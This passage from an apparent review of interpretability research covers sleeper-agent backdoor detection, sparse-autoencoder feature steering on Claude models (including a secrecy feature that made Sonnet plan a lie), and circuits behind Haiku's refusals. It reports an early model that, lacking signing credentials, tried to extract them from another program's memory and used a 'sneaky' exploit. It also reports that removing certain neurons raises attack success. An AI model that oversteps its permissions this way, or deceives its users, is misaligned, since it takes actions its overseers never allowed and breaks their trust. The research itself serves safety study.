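The method also needs two versions of the same model and the data used to train the second. A company checking its own model for poisoned training data would have these, but an outside customer would not. Bricken and colleagues add that their sleeper agents had unusually narrow behaviours, which may have made the relevant features easier to isolate. Some features may also change direction during training for reasons unrelated to behaviour.

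### Later comparisons and newer dictionaries

A crosscoder avoids some of these requirements by learning a single dictionary for two models, which can have different architectures. Anthropic's early crosscoders found sleeper-agent features but could not separate them from many unrelated changes. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that features belonging to only one of the two models are also hard to interpret, because they tend to fire often and on unrelated things.

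*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* describes a test on a much smaller model, SmolLM2-360M. Researchers trained it to write code open to SQL injection, an attack on databases, when the context mentioned 2024 but not 2023. Crosscoders almost entirely failed to isolate the backdoor, scoring below 0.02 in most cases. An autoencoder designed to represent the differences between the model before and after this training scored 0.40, usually with no false positives.

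Crosscoders did much better when combined with the staged design. *Concept Influence* (2026) used this combination to link a sleeper agent's behaviour to its training data. Features from the model-first path scored 0.946 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and those from the data-first path scored 0.912. But the sleeper agent's creators knew what they had put into it, so these results don't show how well the method would find an unsuspected backdoor.

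Anthropic has since found code features that fire while a model is acting on its own initiative. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a session in which an early version of the model had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. It lacked the credentials to sign, so it searched the system for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe or risky code fired at intervals during the session, most strongly when the model suggested using low-level tools to read that memory.

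This is closer to what a safety team needs than a feature that fires on web pages about security. But Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, only signs that it recognised they might be unsafe or cross a boundary. It also found that features related to forbidden actions can make such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, so turning up a feature for risky code might make a model stop and refuse.

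*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the same system card, lists separate features for backdoors, software vulnerabilities and the triggers of malicious programs. All three were active when an early version of the model found and used an exploit that it called "sneaky".

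## Whether the features cause the behaviour their labels name

Clamping a feature tests whether its label describes the feature's effects, not just the text that activates it. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something "and then have no function".

### Why responding to a concept differs from producing it

The encoder calculates a feature's strength from the activity at the middle layer, regardless of how later layers use that activity. If those layers don't use the feature's direction, the term **g** · **d**ᵢ in the attribution formula is zero, and the feature has no effect however strongly it fires. Sonnet might have finished using the information in an earlier layer, or the dictionary might have learned a pattern in the activity that Sonnet never uses.

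A feature can also work against the behaviour its label names, as the scam email feature would if Sonnet used it mainly to warn people about fraud.

Clamping can show that a direction affects a model's output, and Templeton and colleagues have a good argument that the effects also support their labels. They interpreted the features from text in which those features fire, then clamped them on prompts where they were inactive. Sonnet's output still changed in ways that fit the interpretations, which would be a surprising coincidence if the labels were badly wrong. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how Sonnet uses the features.

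Steering is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the team usually had to push features far beyond their natural range. For example, part of a later layer might stay off until a feature passes twice its natural maximum, then respond in proportion to the excess. Steering past that point would trigger a response that the feature never triggers in normal use.

| Feature's activation, as a multiple of its maximum | Effect on the output |
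|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 |

Clamping this feature to 5× would produce a clear effect, even though the feature has no effect on any text in the training data. This case is plausible because transformers contain many units that stay near zero until their input is large enough.

Clamping a feature to a large value can also bring in other concepts, because the directions in a dictionary overlap slightly. Suppose two features have the same maximum and a cosine similarity of 0.2. Clamping the first to 20× its maximum moves the model's activity along the second's direction by 20 × 0.2 = 4 times that maximum. The second feature may then affect the output as much as the one the researcher meant to test.

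Ablating a feature is a fairer test of what it does in normal operation than turning it up, because ablation doesn't push the feature outside its natural range. Templeton and colleagues report ablations for a few harmless prompts, but for hate, scams, bias and secrecy they report only what happened when they turned features up.

### The 2024 demonstrations

| Feature | Clamped to | Result |
|---|---|---|
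| Gender bias awareness (34M/24442848) | 5× | Asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", Sonnet favoured "she" and "her" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession |
| Secrecy or discreetness (1M/268551) | 5× | Thinking out loud on a scratchpad, Sonnet planned to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Sycophantic praise (1M/847723) | 5× | Sonnet called a user a genius for "inventing" the saying "Stop and smell the roses" |
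| Scam emails (34M/15460472) | 10× | Sonnet wrote a scam email in reply to a request it normally refuses |
| Hatred and slurs (no ID given) | 20× | Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

The scam result supports the feature's label because clamping the feature seems to have affected what Sonnet wrote as well as its decision to comply. The user asked only for an email asking someone to send money, which honest people also write. Sonnet normally refused, on the grounds that getting money by deception is fraud. With the feature clamped, it wrote an urgent appeal that gave a vague misfortune as the reason, named an enormous sum and promised repayment with interest. If clamping had only suppressed the refusal, we would expect an ordinary request to a friend. Clamping the feature while Sonnet wrote a thank-you note would be a stricter test, because Sonnet would have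 no refusal to overcome.

The hate result is harder to interpret. The team clamped the feature to 20×, twice the upper end of their usual range. Sonnet called itself biased and wrote that someone should remove it from the internet. The team found this unnerving and thought it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts", with clamping forcing Sonnet to do something it had been trained to resist. But many features respond both to a thing and to discussion of it. If this one also responds to people denouncing racists, a very high value could produce both the abuse and the denunciation without any conflict. Repeating the experiment on the model before its safety training would help distinguish the two explanations, since that model would have no trained resistance. The team stresses that the result does not mean Sonnet would say racist things in normal use.

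A later repeat of the nurse experiment makes the change in pronouns look less impressive. In the original paper, three of Sonnet's five unsteered completions used "she" or "her". When Durmus and colleagues ran the prompt again without steering, five of six did. The clearer effect is the comment about women in nursing, which closely matches the text that activates the feature. At a steering factor of 12, Sonnet stayed on the feature's subject but didn't complete the sentence. It greeted the user and talked about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

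The secrecy feature could make Sonnet plan a lie, which is worse than its label suggests. Its printed examples include covert operations, but also someone giving to a synagogue under a pseudonym. The donation example would not lead a reader to expect this effect.

In another experiment, the team told Sonnet a word and asked it to forget it, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in its prompt. Sonnet normally claimed to have complied. When the team clamped the feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas (1M/284095) to 2× its maximum just before the final reply, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it. A reader who knew only the feature's label could as easily have predicted indecision. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty (1M/560566) had the same effect, as its label would suggest. This experiment is closer to normal operation than the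 others because the conflict feature was already active at that point and the clamp was fairly mild.

Templeton and colleagues noted that their method could give misleading results if a feature's effects differed from its activation patterns. They said they had "not seen evidence" of this, but they had tested only a few features, mostly with a single prompt each.

### Steering vectors built from a few examples

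Even if a feature has the right effect, a researcher may not need a dictionary to produce it. In seven cases, the team compared features with a simpler method, which starts with one or two texts that involve a concept and one or two that do not. For each group, the researchers averaged Sonnet's middle-layer activity on the last token of each text, then subtracted one average from the other. They added the resulting steering vector to Sonnet's activity in varying amounts.

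| Concept | Feature steered usefully | Steering vector steered usefully |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Secrecy | Yes | No |
| Sycophancy | Yes | No |
| Code errors | Yes | No |
| Self-improving AI | Yes | No |
| Developing methamphetamine | Yes | No |

The researchers adjusted the strength of each vector by hand, raising it when nothing changed and lowering it when the output turned to nonsense. They admit that this wasn't systematic, but were convinced they had not missed a useful setting. They also tried to interpret the vectors from the texts that activated them most, as they do with features, but could not make sense of any of them.

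A likely reason for the failures is that so few examples leave a lot of noise. Comparing two texts picks up every difference between them, including topic, tone and length. More examples would average much of this out, and the team cautions that other methods might then match or outperform features.

Later results on Google's Gemma 2 9B support this caution. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, cite scores from AxBench, a benchmark on which steered replies score well if they include the intended concept, read fluently and follow the user's instructions. At layer 20, vectors made by subtracting averages scored 0.322 and SAE features scored 0.191. At layer 31, the scores were much closer, at 0.158 and 0.140. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07 in both cases. The dispute has continued, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its full title that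 sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

### A larger test on social bias

In October 2024, Anthropic published a study by Esin Durmus and colleagues, who steered Sonnet with 29 features from the 34M dictionary and measured the effects on five sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, BBQ, tests for nine kinds of social bias by asking about people from different groups, often without giving enough information to answer. Two others asked for opinions on abortion and immigration. The last two, MMLU and PubMedQA, tested general knowledge and understanding of medical research, to show whether steering had damaged the model.

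The researchers tried steering factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on the knowledge tests stayed reasonably high between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. To their surprise, the range was the same for all 29 features. They refer readers to the original paper for the steering details, so a factor of 5 probably means 5× a feature's maximum. If so, the scam and hate demonstrations both used steering outside this range, which had probably impaired Sonnet's general abilities.

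The next table gives results from within the range. Most compare a factor of −5 with a factor of 5, but the two for "multiple perspectives" compare 0 with 5. Durmus and colleagues report the changes as percentages, but they seem to mean percentage points, since they describe a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%.

| Feature steered | What the researchers measured | Change | Does the label predict it? |
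|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50 | Yes |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47 | Yes |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | About −25 | Yes |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Age bias | −17 | Plausibly |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Disability bias | −7 | Plausibly |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10 | The subject, but not the direction |
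| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13 | No |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 | No |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9 | The direction, but not how small it is |

Steering with the gender bias awareness feature raised Sonnet's gender bias score, although more awareness might seem likely to reduce bias. The researchers suggest that steering made Sonnet focus on gender, which the test counted as bias. The same feature changed the age bias score even more than the gender bias score, although it does not necessarily fire on text about age.

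The immigration results are the strongest evidence against choosing features by label. Turning up the anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as turning up the feature for immigrants taking jobs.

From results like these, Durmus and colleagues conclude that there is a "disconnect" between the contexts that activate a feature and the behaviour it produces. They chose the features by the contexts that activate them, and they see no inherent reason why those contexts should correspond to the behaviour. In May, by contrast, Templeton and colleagues had seen no evidence of a disconnect.

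But side effects on other topics don't prove that a label is wrong. The researchers also tried to change Sonnet's answers with written instructions to hold certain views, and these had side effects too.

| Instruction to Sonnet | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generally support abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Strongly oppose abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |
| Generally support immigration | 29.6% | 4.3% |
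| Strongly oppose immigration | 51.0% | 55.2% |

An instruction to oppose abortion is still about abortion even if it also changes Sonnet's answers on immigration. Sonnet presumably links the two topics because people who write about them often do. The anti-abortion feature may have affected immigration answers for the same reason, in which case its label could be accurate.

This explanation doesn't apply to the immigration feature, however. The share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 4.3% to 55.2% depending on the instructions about immigration, so the answers were easy to change. Yet the feature shifted the share by only 3.9 points, which means it didn't do what its label suggests. This may be because it fires on the idea of immigrants taking jobs whether the writer believes it or is arguing against it. Strengthening it might then make the subject more prominent in Sonnet's processing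 without pushing the answers toward either side.

### The features that reduced bias

Durmus and colleagues found two features, one for neutrality and impartiality and one for multiple perspectives and balance, that tended to lower bias scores on all nine BBQ categories. The largest reductions were for age, disability and physical appearance. With the multiple perspectives feature at a factor of 5, the overall bias score fell by about 3% and accuracy stayed about the same. The neutrality feature lowered accuracy somewhat.

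The effects went in the direction these labels predict, across a wide range of subjects. But a model can appear less biased on BBQ by choosing "not enough information", or a similar answer, which every question includes. Choosing it more often would reduce the model's reliance on stereotypes, but would also make it get more questions wrong when the text did supply the answer. The neutrality feature's loss of accuracy fits this pattern. The multiple perspectives feature preserved accuracy, so it is more promising, although multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of how either feature would affect Sonnet's advice to a manager or its stories about nurses.

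Steering a feature for political neutrality upwards raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split that fits the label well. The same steering also raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points. Someone who looked only at the direction of these changes, without considering the model's starting point, might call this a conservative feature.

Several weaknesses limit what the study can show about labels in general. It covered only 29 of millions of features, all chosen for their connection to bias or politics. The researchers drew only ten answers per question, which made small effects hard to distinguish from noise. They also steered the model while it read the question, so a feature may have changed how Sonnet interpreted the question as well as how it answered. They did not test random directions, so it is unclear how much steering of the same strength in an arbitrary direction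 would have changed the scores.

### Features that read and features that write

In 2025, Arad and colleagues offered an explanation for the mismatch. They distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text a model is reading, from output features, which mainly influence the words it is about to write.

To tell them apart, the researchers first convert a feature's decoder direction directly into scores for possible next tokens and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. For the output score, they strengthen the feature while the model continues the words "In my experience," and measure how likely those tokens become.

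One feature in Gemma 2 2B had an input score of 0.82 because it fired on the word "primary", but its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering with it did little, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". Another feature made words for hair more likely. It had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Across thousands of features in two sizes of Gemma 2, few scored high on both. Arad and colleagues conclude that the text that activates a feature is a poor predictor of whether the feature will be good for steering.

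They report that choosing features by output score makes steering two to three times as effective, but that figure compares their results with the lower scores that AxBench's creators had published. The gain was smaller in their own runs. At layer 20, the score rose from 0.293 for unselected features to 0.546 for those with high output scores, a little less than double. At layer 31, it rose from 0.387 to 0.470, or by about a fifth.

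Input scores were highest in the early layers and output scores in the late ones. Features in the middle layers, where Anthropic trained its Sonnet dictionaries, tended to score low on both. These features may still affect behaviour, because the scores only register features connected to particular words. A feature for secrecy or manipulation could change a whole plan without favouring any single word. But the low scores are a reason not to assume that a middle-layer feature's effects will match its triggers.

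### Labels that hold at one strength or in one context

A single successful demonstration can also mislead because a feature may do different things at different strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that fires when the model disclaims having thoughts or feelings. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's replies to questions about itself contained such a disclaimer. Turning the feature up lowered this figure to 34.4% at a moderate strength and to zero at a high one, although it should have raised it. At the moderate strength, the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation.

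Most of those replies were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 avoided repeated phrases and kept a varied vocabulary. Turning down a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B left the text almost as varied as usual but replaced many of the disclaimers with a collective "we" voice, which appeared in 5.6% of normal replies and all of the steered ones. The researchers conclude that a label based on top examples may describe only what a direction does at its usual strength. They found no other coherent case among 50 features in Qwen, which they attribute to the model's output breaking down at the strengths where a switch might have appeared.

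Their work also shows why comparisons with random directions matter. Pushing Qwen's activity in random directions, hard enough to distort it as much as strong feature steering did, reduced the variety of its vocabulary by about a third, but most of the soup recipes it wrote were still recognisable as recipes. Random pushes can make a model's writing worse, but they would be very unlikely to produce a scam email or racist abuse. Anthropic's most specific demonstrations are therefore unlikely to be explained by general damage, even though they lacked a control.

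Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoided extreme values. They removed features from Gemma 2 2B in contexts where the features were naturally active, and recorded how the scores for the next token changed. If a feature controlled a particular behaviour, removing it should have changed the scores in much the same way each time, but few features did this.

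Features connected to facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly organised effects, though these usually varied along several directions rather than one. Effects were much more scattered for features active while the model copied words or followed rules from the prompt, probably because removing a feature that helps with copying affects one word in one prompt and a different word in the next. Such a feature can be easy to label and important to the model without having any fixed effect on its output.

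Nobody has published this test for Sonnet's harm features. A feature for slurs might behave like a fact, since it concerns a limited set of words. A feature for deception could be more like copying, and support whatever false statement fits the context. In that case, it would be hard to predict what the feature does elsewhere from Sonnet's lie on the scratchpad.

### When the label is right but the side effects are large

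A feature can cause the behaviour its label names and still be impractical to use. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) wanted Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini to refuse harmful requests more often. They doubted that labels would predict the effects of steering, so they instead collected the features that were active while the model refused one dangerous request, turned up each one, and kept the one that most reliably increased refusals.

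| Measure | No steering | Feature set to 10 | Feature set to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on school mathematics problems | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

(The settings here are raw activation values, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's multiples of a maximum.)

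The refusals of safe requests are not very surprising for a feature that promotes refusal. The loss of accuracy is more surprising, because the model did not refuse any of the knowledge or mathematics questions but got more of them wrong. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that features involved in refusal may be more entangled with a model's general abilities than previously thought. Even a label that describes a feature's main effect well does not indicate this kind of side effect.

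Researchers are still looking for ways to predict the side effects of steering. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) describes an attempt to do so from easily computed statistics, such as how often a feature fires and which other features fire with it. The researchers knew of no earlier method for predicting, without steering, which features would have stable effects and few side effects.

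Another approach is to change the labels. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) recommends describing features by their effects when the purpose is steering, and reports that combining these descriptions with the usual descriptions of activating text works best. For Anthropic's internal conflict feature, a combined label might read "fires on dilemmas and divided loyalties; when strengthened, made Sonnet admit that it had not forgotten a word". The effect in the second half could not have been inferred from the feature's top examples.

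## How Claude 3.5 Haiku connects harm features to a refusal

In the steering experiments, researchers changed one feature at a time and examined the text that Sonnet then wrote. This didn't show which other features the change acted through. The published list labels each feature but also doesn't report which features activate or suppress which others. Templeton and colleagues wrote that a deeper analysis would probably require understanding the circuits (groups of interacting features) that the safety-relevant features belong to.

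In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that attempt this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller production model released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to many of Haiku's behaviours, including its refusal of harmful requests.

### The cross-layer transcoder

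A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity at one point in a model from that same activity, so it doesn't perform any of the model's computation. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. If the predictions are good enough, researchers can replace the MLP layer with the transcoder and follow the computation from one feature to the next.

Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Haiku. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The activation of feature i is

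aᵢ = JumpReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x**)

where **x** is the residual stream vector at the feature's own layer and **e**ᵢ is its encoder vector. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer m is

**ŷ**ₘ = Σᵢ aᵢ **d**ᵢ,ₘ

The sum covers every feature in layers 1 to m, and **d**ᵢ,ₘ is the vector through which feature i contributes to layer m. Training minimises

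L = Σₘ ‖**y**ₘ − **ŷ**ₘ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖**d**ᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here **y**ₘ is the real MLP output, **d**ᵢ is all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so once a feature is strongly active, further activity adds almost nothing to the penalty. This should cause less shrinkage than in the Sonnet dictionaries.

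The results are simpler because a CLT feature can write to several layers. If a concept influenced ten layers, separate transcoders for each layer might need ten similar features in total, while a CLT might need only one.

The Haiku dictionary has 30 million features spread across all the model's layers. Sonnet's largest dictionary had about 12 million live features and covered only the middle layer.

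A CLT is an imperfect replacement for a model's MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features on a small 18-layer model, using tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the CLT in place, the most likely next token matched the original model's about half the time. Errors at one layer affect the layers after it, so the CLT alone is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer.

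### From features to an attribution graph

To study one prompt, the researchers build a "local replacement model" that corrects the CLT's errors on that prompt. At each layer and token, they measure the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's estimate, and add it back as a fixed quantity called an error node. Error nodes can't be interpreted, so a graph that depends heavily on them leaves part of the model's computation unexplained.

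The CLT doesn't replace attention. The researchers run the real model on the prompt, record how much each token draws on each earlier one, and hold this pattern fixed. They also fix the factors the model uses to rescale its activity.

With these corrections, the local replacement model produces exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, but it might compute that output differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but can diverge from it further away. The researchers therefore treat the graph as a source of hypotheses and test them on Haiku itself.

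An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely output tokens. An edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ w(s→t)

In words, the weight is the source's activation multiplied by the effect that each unit of that activation has on the target. The second factor, called the virtual weight, is

w(s→t) = Σₘ **d**ₛ,ₘ · Jₘ**e**ₜ

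The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target's layer. The matrix Jₘ accounts for the routes from each of these layers to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The virtual weight is therefore large if the source's output, when it reaches the target, points in the direction of the target's encoder vector.

Sonnet's attribution scores also multiplied a feature's strength by its effect per unit, but they measured effects only on the output. For Haiku, the target can be another feature, so researchers can trace effects through several steps. With attention and rescaling frozen, the edges into a feature add up exactly to the value that JumpReLU compares with the threshold.

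The following invented numbers show how this works for a harmful-request feature with a threshold of 1.

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing chemicals | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Conversation with an assistant | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Cleaning | 5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.2 |
| **Total** | | | **3.5** |

The total is above the threshold, so the harmful-request feature is active at 3.5. Setting the "dangers" feature to zero would lower the total to 1.5, so the harmful-request feature would stay on, but more weakly. Clamping the "dangers" feature to −2× its original activation would change its edge to −4.0 and the total to −2.5, which would switch the harmful-request feature off.

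A full graph is too large to read, because roughly a hundred features are active at each token and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers therefore prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The pruned graph typically keeps about a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

The graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group features with related meanings into supernodes by hand. They choose the labels and groups before running their tests, so they can't adjust the groups to fit the results. The groups are still subjective, and the published graphs are examples where the method worked.

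### The bleach and ammonia request

One of these graphs concerns a request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will write an advertisement for either substance alone, but it refuses this request because mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. No single word in the prompt is harmful, which makes this a better test than a request containing the word "bomb".

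Anthropic finetuned Claude to begin refusals with "I apologize". The researchers therefore traced the graph back from the first word of Haiku's reply, "I". As simplified in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the main path is as follows:

1. Features for individual words respond to "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia", while others recognise a human making a request to an assistant.
2. The word features help to activate a supernode for the dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia, which also covers related household products such as vinegar.
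3. The danger features and the conversation features help to activate features for a harmful request from a human.
4. These activate features for an assistant that should refuse, followed by features that favour "I" as the first word of a refusal.

The boundaries between the groups in the last two steps are fuzzy. The graph also has a side branch with features for an assistant warning a user. The danger features activate this branch, but the assistant and refusal features suppress it. The researchers suggest that finetuning trained Haiku so strongly to give its standard refusal that the refusal overrides an otherwise appropriate warning.

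The researchers then suppressed three of the supernodes in the real model and recorded its most likely reply each time.

| Supernode suppressed | Effect inside Haiku | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of bleach and ammonia | The refusal and warning features weaken | Haiku writes the advertisement, but adds a warning later |
| Harmful request | The immediate refusal disappears, but the danger features remain | A public safety announcement instead of an advertisement |
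| Human and assistant | The default refusal disappears, and nothing holds back the warning features | An immediate warning |

The warning in the first reply came late because the researchers suppressed the danger features only in the prompt. Those features could become active again when Haiku itself wrote "bleach" and "ammonia."

The public safety announcement is the most informative result because suppressing the harmful-request features stopped the refusal without removing Haiku's knowledge of the hazard. If the intervention had damaged Haiku's understanding of the prompt, we would expect a cheerful advertisement or nonsense. The result suggests that knowing about a danger and treating the request as harmful are separate steps.

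The researchers call these interventions ablations, but they clamped the supernodes to −2× or −3× their original activation instead of zero. As in the invented example, a negative value can switch off a feature that would stay active if one of its inputs were set to zero. The experiments show that suppressing these features this strongly can stop a refusal, but not that Haiku would have complied if the danger features had just been absent. The researchers also don't report suppressing unrelated features equally strongly on this prompt for comparison.

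Changes inside the model are weaker evidence than changes in its replies. When the researchers intervene, they hold the features in earlier layers at fixed values, so effects in those layers match the graph automatically. They regard the model's output as the most important check because it doesn't have this problem.

Haiku can also begin with "I apologize" when it doesn't know an answer, so an opening "I" isn't enough to distinguish this kind of refusal from a harm refusal. The circuits work quite differently. When Haiku was asked which sport the invented person Michael Batkin plays, "can't answer" features activated. These features seem to be on by default in any conversation with a user, and features for familiar people and topics normally suppress them. A harm refusal instead seems to need something to turn it on.

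### From particular harms to harmful requests

A direct request for bomb-making instructions produces a similar chain. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons, which combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for dangerous weapon requests, then broader ones for harmful requests and refusals.

In its reply to a prompt designed to get around the refusal, Haiku had spelled out the word "BOMB" but had not yet refused. When Lindsey and colleagues activated a "make a bomb" feature on that word at 10× the strength it reached later in the reply, the harmful-request features became active and Haiku could refuse immediately. They also tried activating features that respond to "bomb" more generally, at a range of strengths, but this raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to at most 6%. A feature for a dangerous subject may therefore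 have little effect on refusal unless Haiku also represents a request to do something dangerous.

To look beyond single prompts, the researchers used the CLT's global weights, which estimate how features interact in general. Raw weights can be misleading because of interference, where two features may have a strong connection but rarely be active together. The researchers therefore used an adjusted version, target-weighted expected residual attribution, which averages the effect on a target and gives more weight to cases where the target is strongly active.

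The paper traces the weights backwards from a general harmful-request feature. Many of the features that feed into it represent specific harms and are not tied to conversations with an assistant. The paper shows three of these, for assassination, criminals and blackmail. Tracing the weights forwards from the harmful-request feature leads to refusal features in later layers.

The researchers also made attribution graphs for 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests for testing refusals, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these were strongly connected to one another in the global weights.

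This suggests a hierarchy with two main kinds of feature below the refusal itself:

| Kind of feature | Where it is usually active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific harm | Text like that used in pretraining | Backdoors in the context of hacking |
| Harmful request | Conversations in which a user asks an assistant for something harmful or inappropriate | Many kinds of harmful request |

Features for specific harms activate features for harmful requests, which activate refusal features. The influential features fall loosely into several groups according to their decoder vectors. The researchers take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no test.

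The same pattern appears in at least one other model. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes tests of Google's Gemma-2-2b-it on three prompts that it nearly refused. Gemma answered all three, but each prompt activated features that could cause a refusal. A question about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, for example, activated one for infectious disease. Another prompt asked how to get a client to transfer money for a service, an ordinary question that uses the vocabulary of a scam.

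None of the published Haiku examples shows a slur, stereotype or scam email leading to a refusal. Results from the 200 prompts suggest that the harmful-request features are general enough to cover such cases, but these results are averages over a mixed set, so they do not show how well the features work for any one kind of harm.

### A refusal feature that works through attention

Refusal features can also affect replies that do not look like refusals. In November 2025, Anthropic reported preliminary work in which Haiku answered 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two possible answers. Haiku got all of them right under normal conditions, but only 48.1% right when the person asking had announced a harmful plan.

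Haiku still seemed to represent which answer was correct. A "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option than the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The problem was in Haiku's attention heads. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing its "key" with a "query" from the current token, then draws most of its information from the tokens with the highest scores. Some of Haiku's heads normally pick out the correct answer this way.

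After a harmful statement, a "refuse and redirect" feature contributed to the query, and features for detecting harm contributed to the keys. Together they lowered the attention scores, with an interaction 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. As a result, the two answers had similar scores, and the wrong one often scored slightly higher.

Steering negatively on the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Turning down a harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not reliably help, but turning it up on the wrong answer restored accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that Haiku's assessment of harm may be spread over more features and layers than its decision to redirect.

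An accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing would produce. A model that withheld every correct answer would score close to zero, so the result looks more like interference than a consistent strategy.

The researchers found a similar interaction when a user asked for a fake invoice to commit fraud and Haiku offered a template for a genuine one. This example is the closest the Haiku work comes to the scam features on the Sonnet list. An attribution graph would not show the interaction because it treats the attention pattern as fixed.

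### Whether finetuning does the wiring

Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that the hierarchy develops in two stages. A model first learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining. Finetuning then connects them to general harmful-request features, which trigger refusals.

Their first piece of evidence is that specific-harm features are mostly active on text like that used in pretraining, while harmful-request features are mostly active in conversations with an assistant. The second is that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features.

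Both findings fit the hypothesis, but neither is strong evidence for it. A dictionary is unlikely to learn a feature for something that rarely appears in its training data, as the Sonnet team found with chemical elements and cities. Web pages contain few examples of an AI assistant refusing a request, so a dictionary trained on them might lack refusal features even if the model had them. A better test would compare Haiku's features before and after finetuning, as Bricken and colleagues did with sleeper agents.

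The multiple-choice study compared Haiku with its base model, the version before finetuning. The base model answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements, so something about the behaviour changed after pretraining. The researchers leave open whether finetuning created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

Open models suggest that finetuning usually builds on a tendency to refuse that the base model already has. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post, reports that base models refuse some harmful requests. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the base and chat versions used the same "refusal direction", and adding it to the base model's activity produced more refusals. The results were less clear for LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT. Newer base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in the web text used for pretraining.

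In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible for these early refusals. They trained a mask to select MLP neurons in a base model, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The training favored masks where the selected neurons produced refusals on their own and the rest of the model complied with harmful requests. In each of three models, the selected neurons made up less than 1% of the total.

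| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Attack success, intact model | Attack success, selected neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0% | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.2% | 32.7% | 88.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.6% | 42.1% | 88.1% |

The first column of results comes from BeaverTails and the other two from HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests. Removing the same number of random neurons had much smaller effects.

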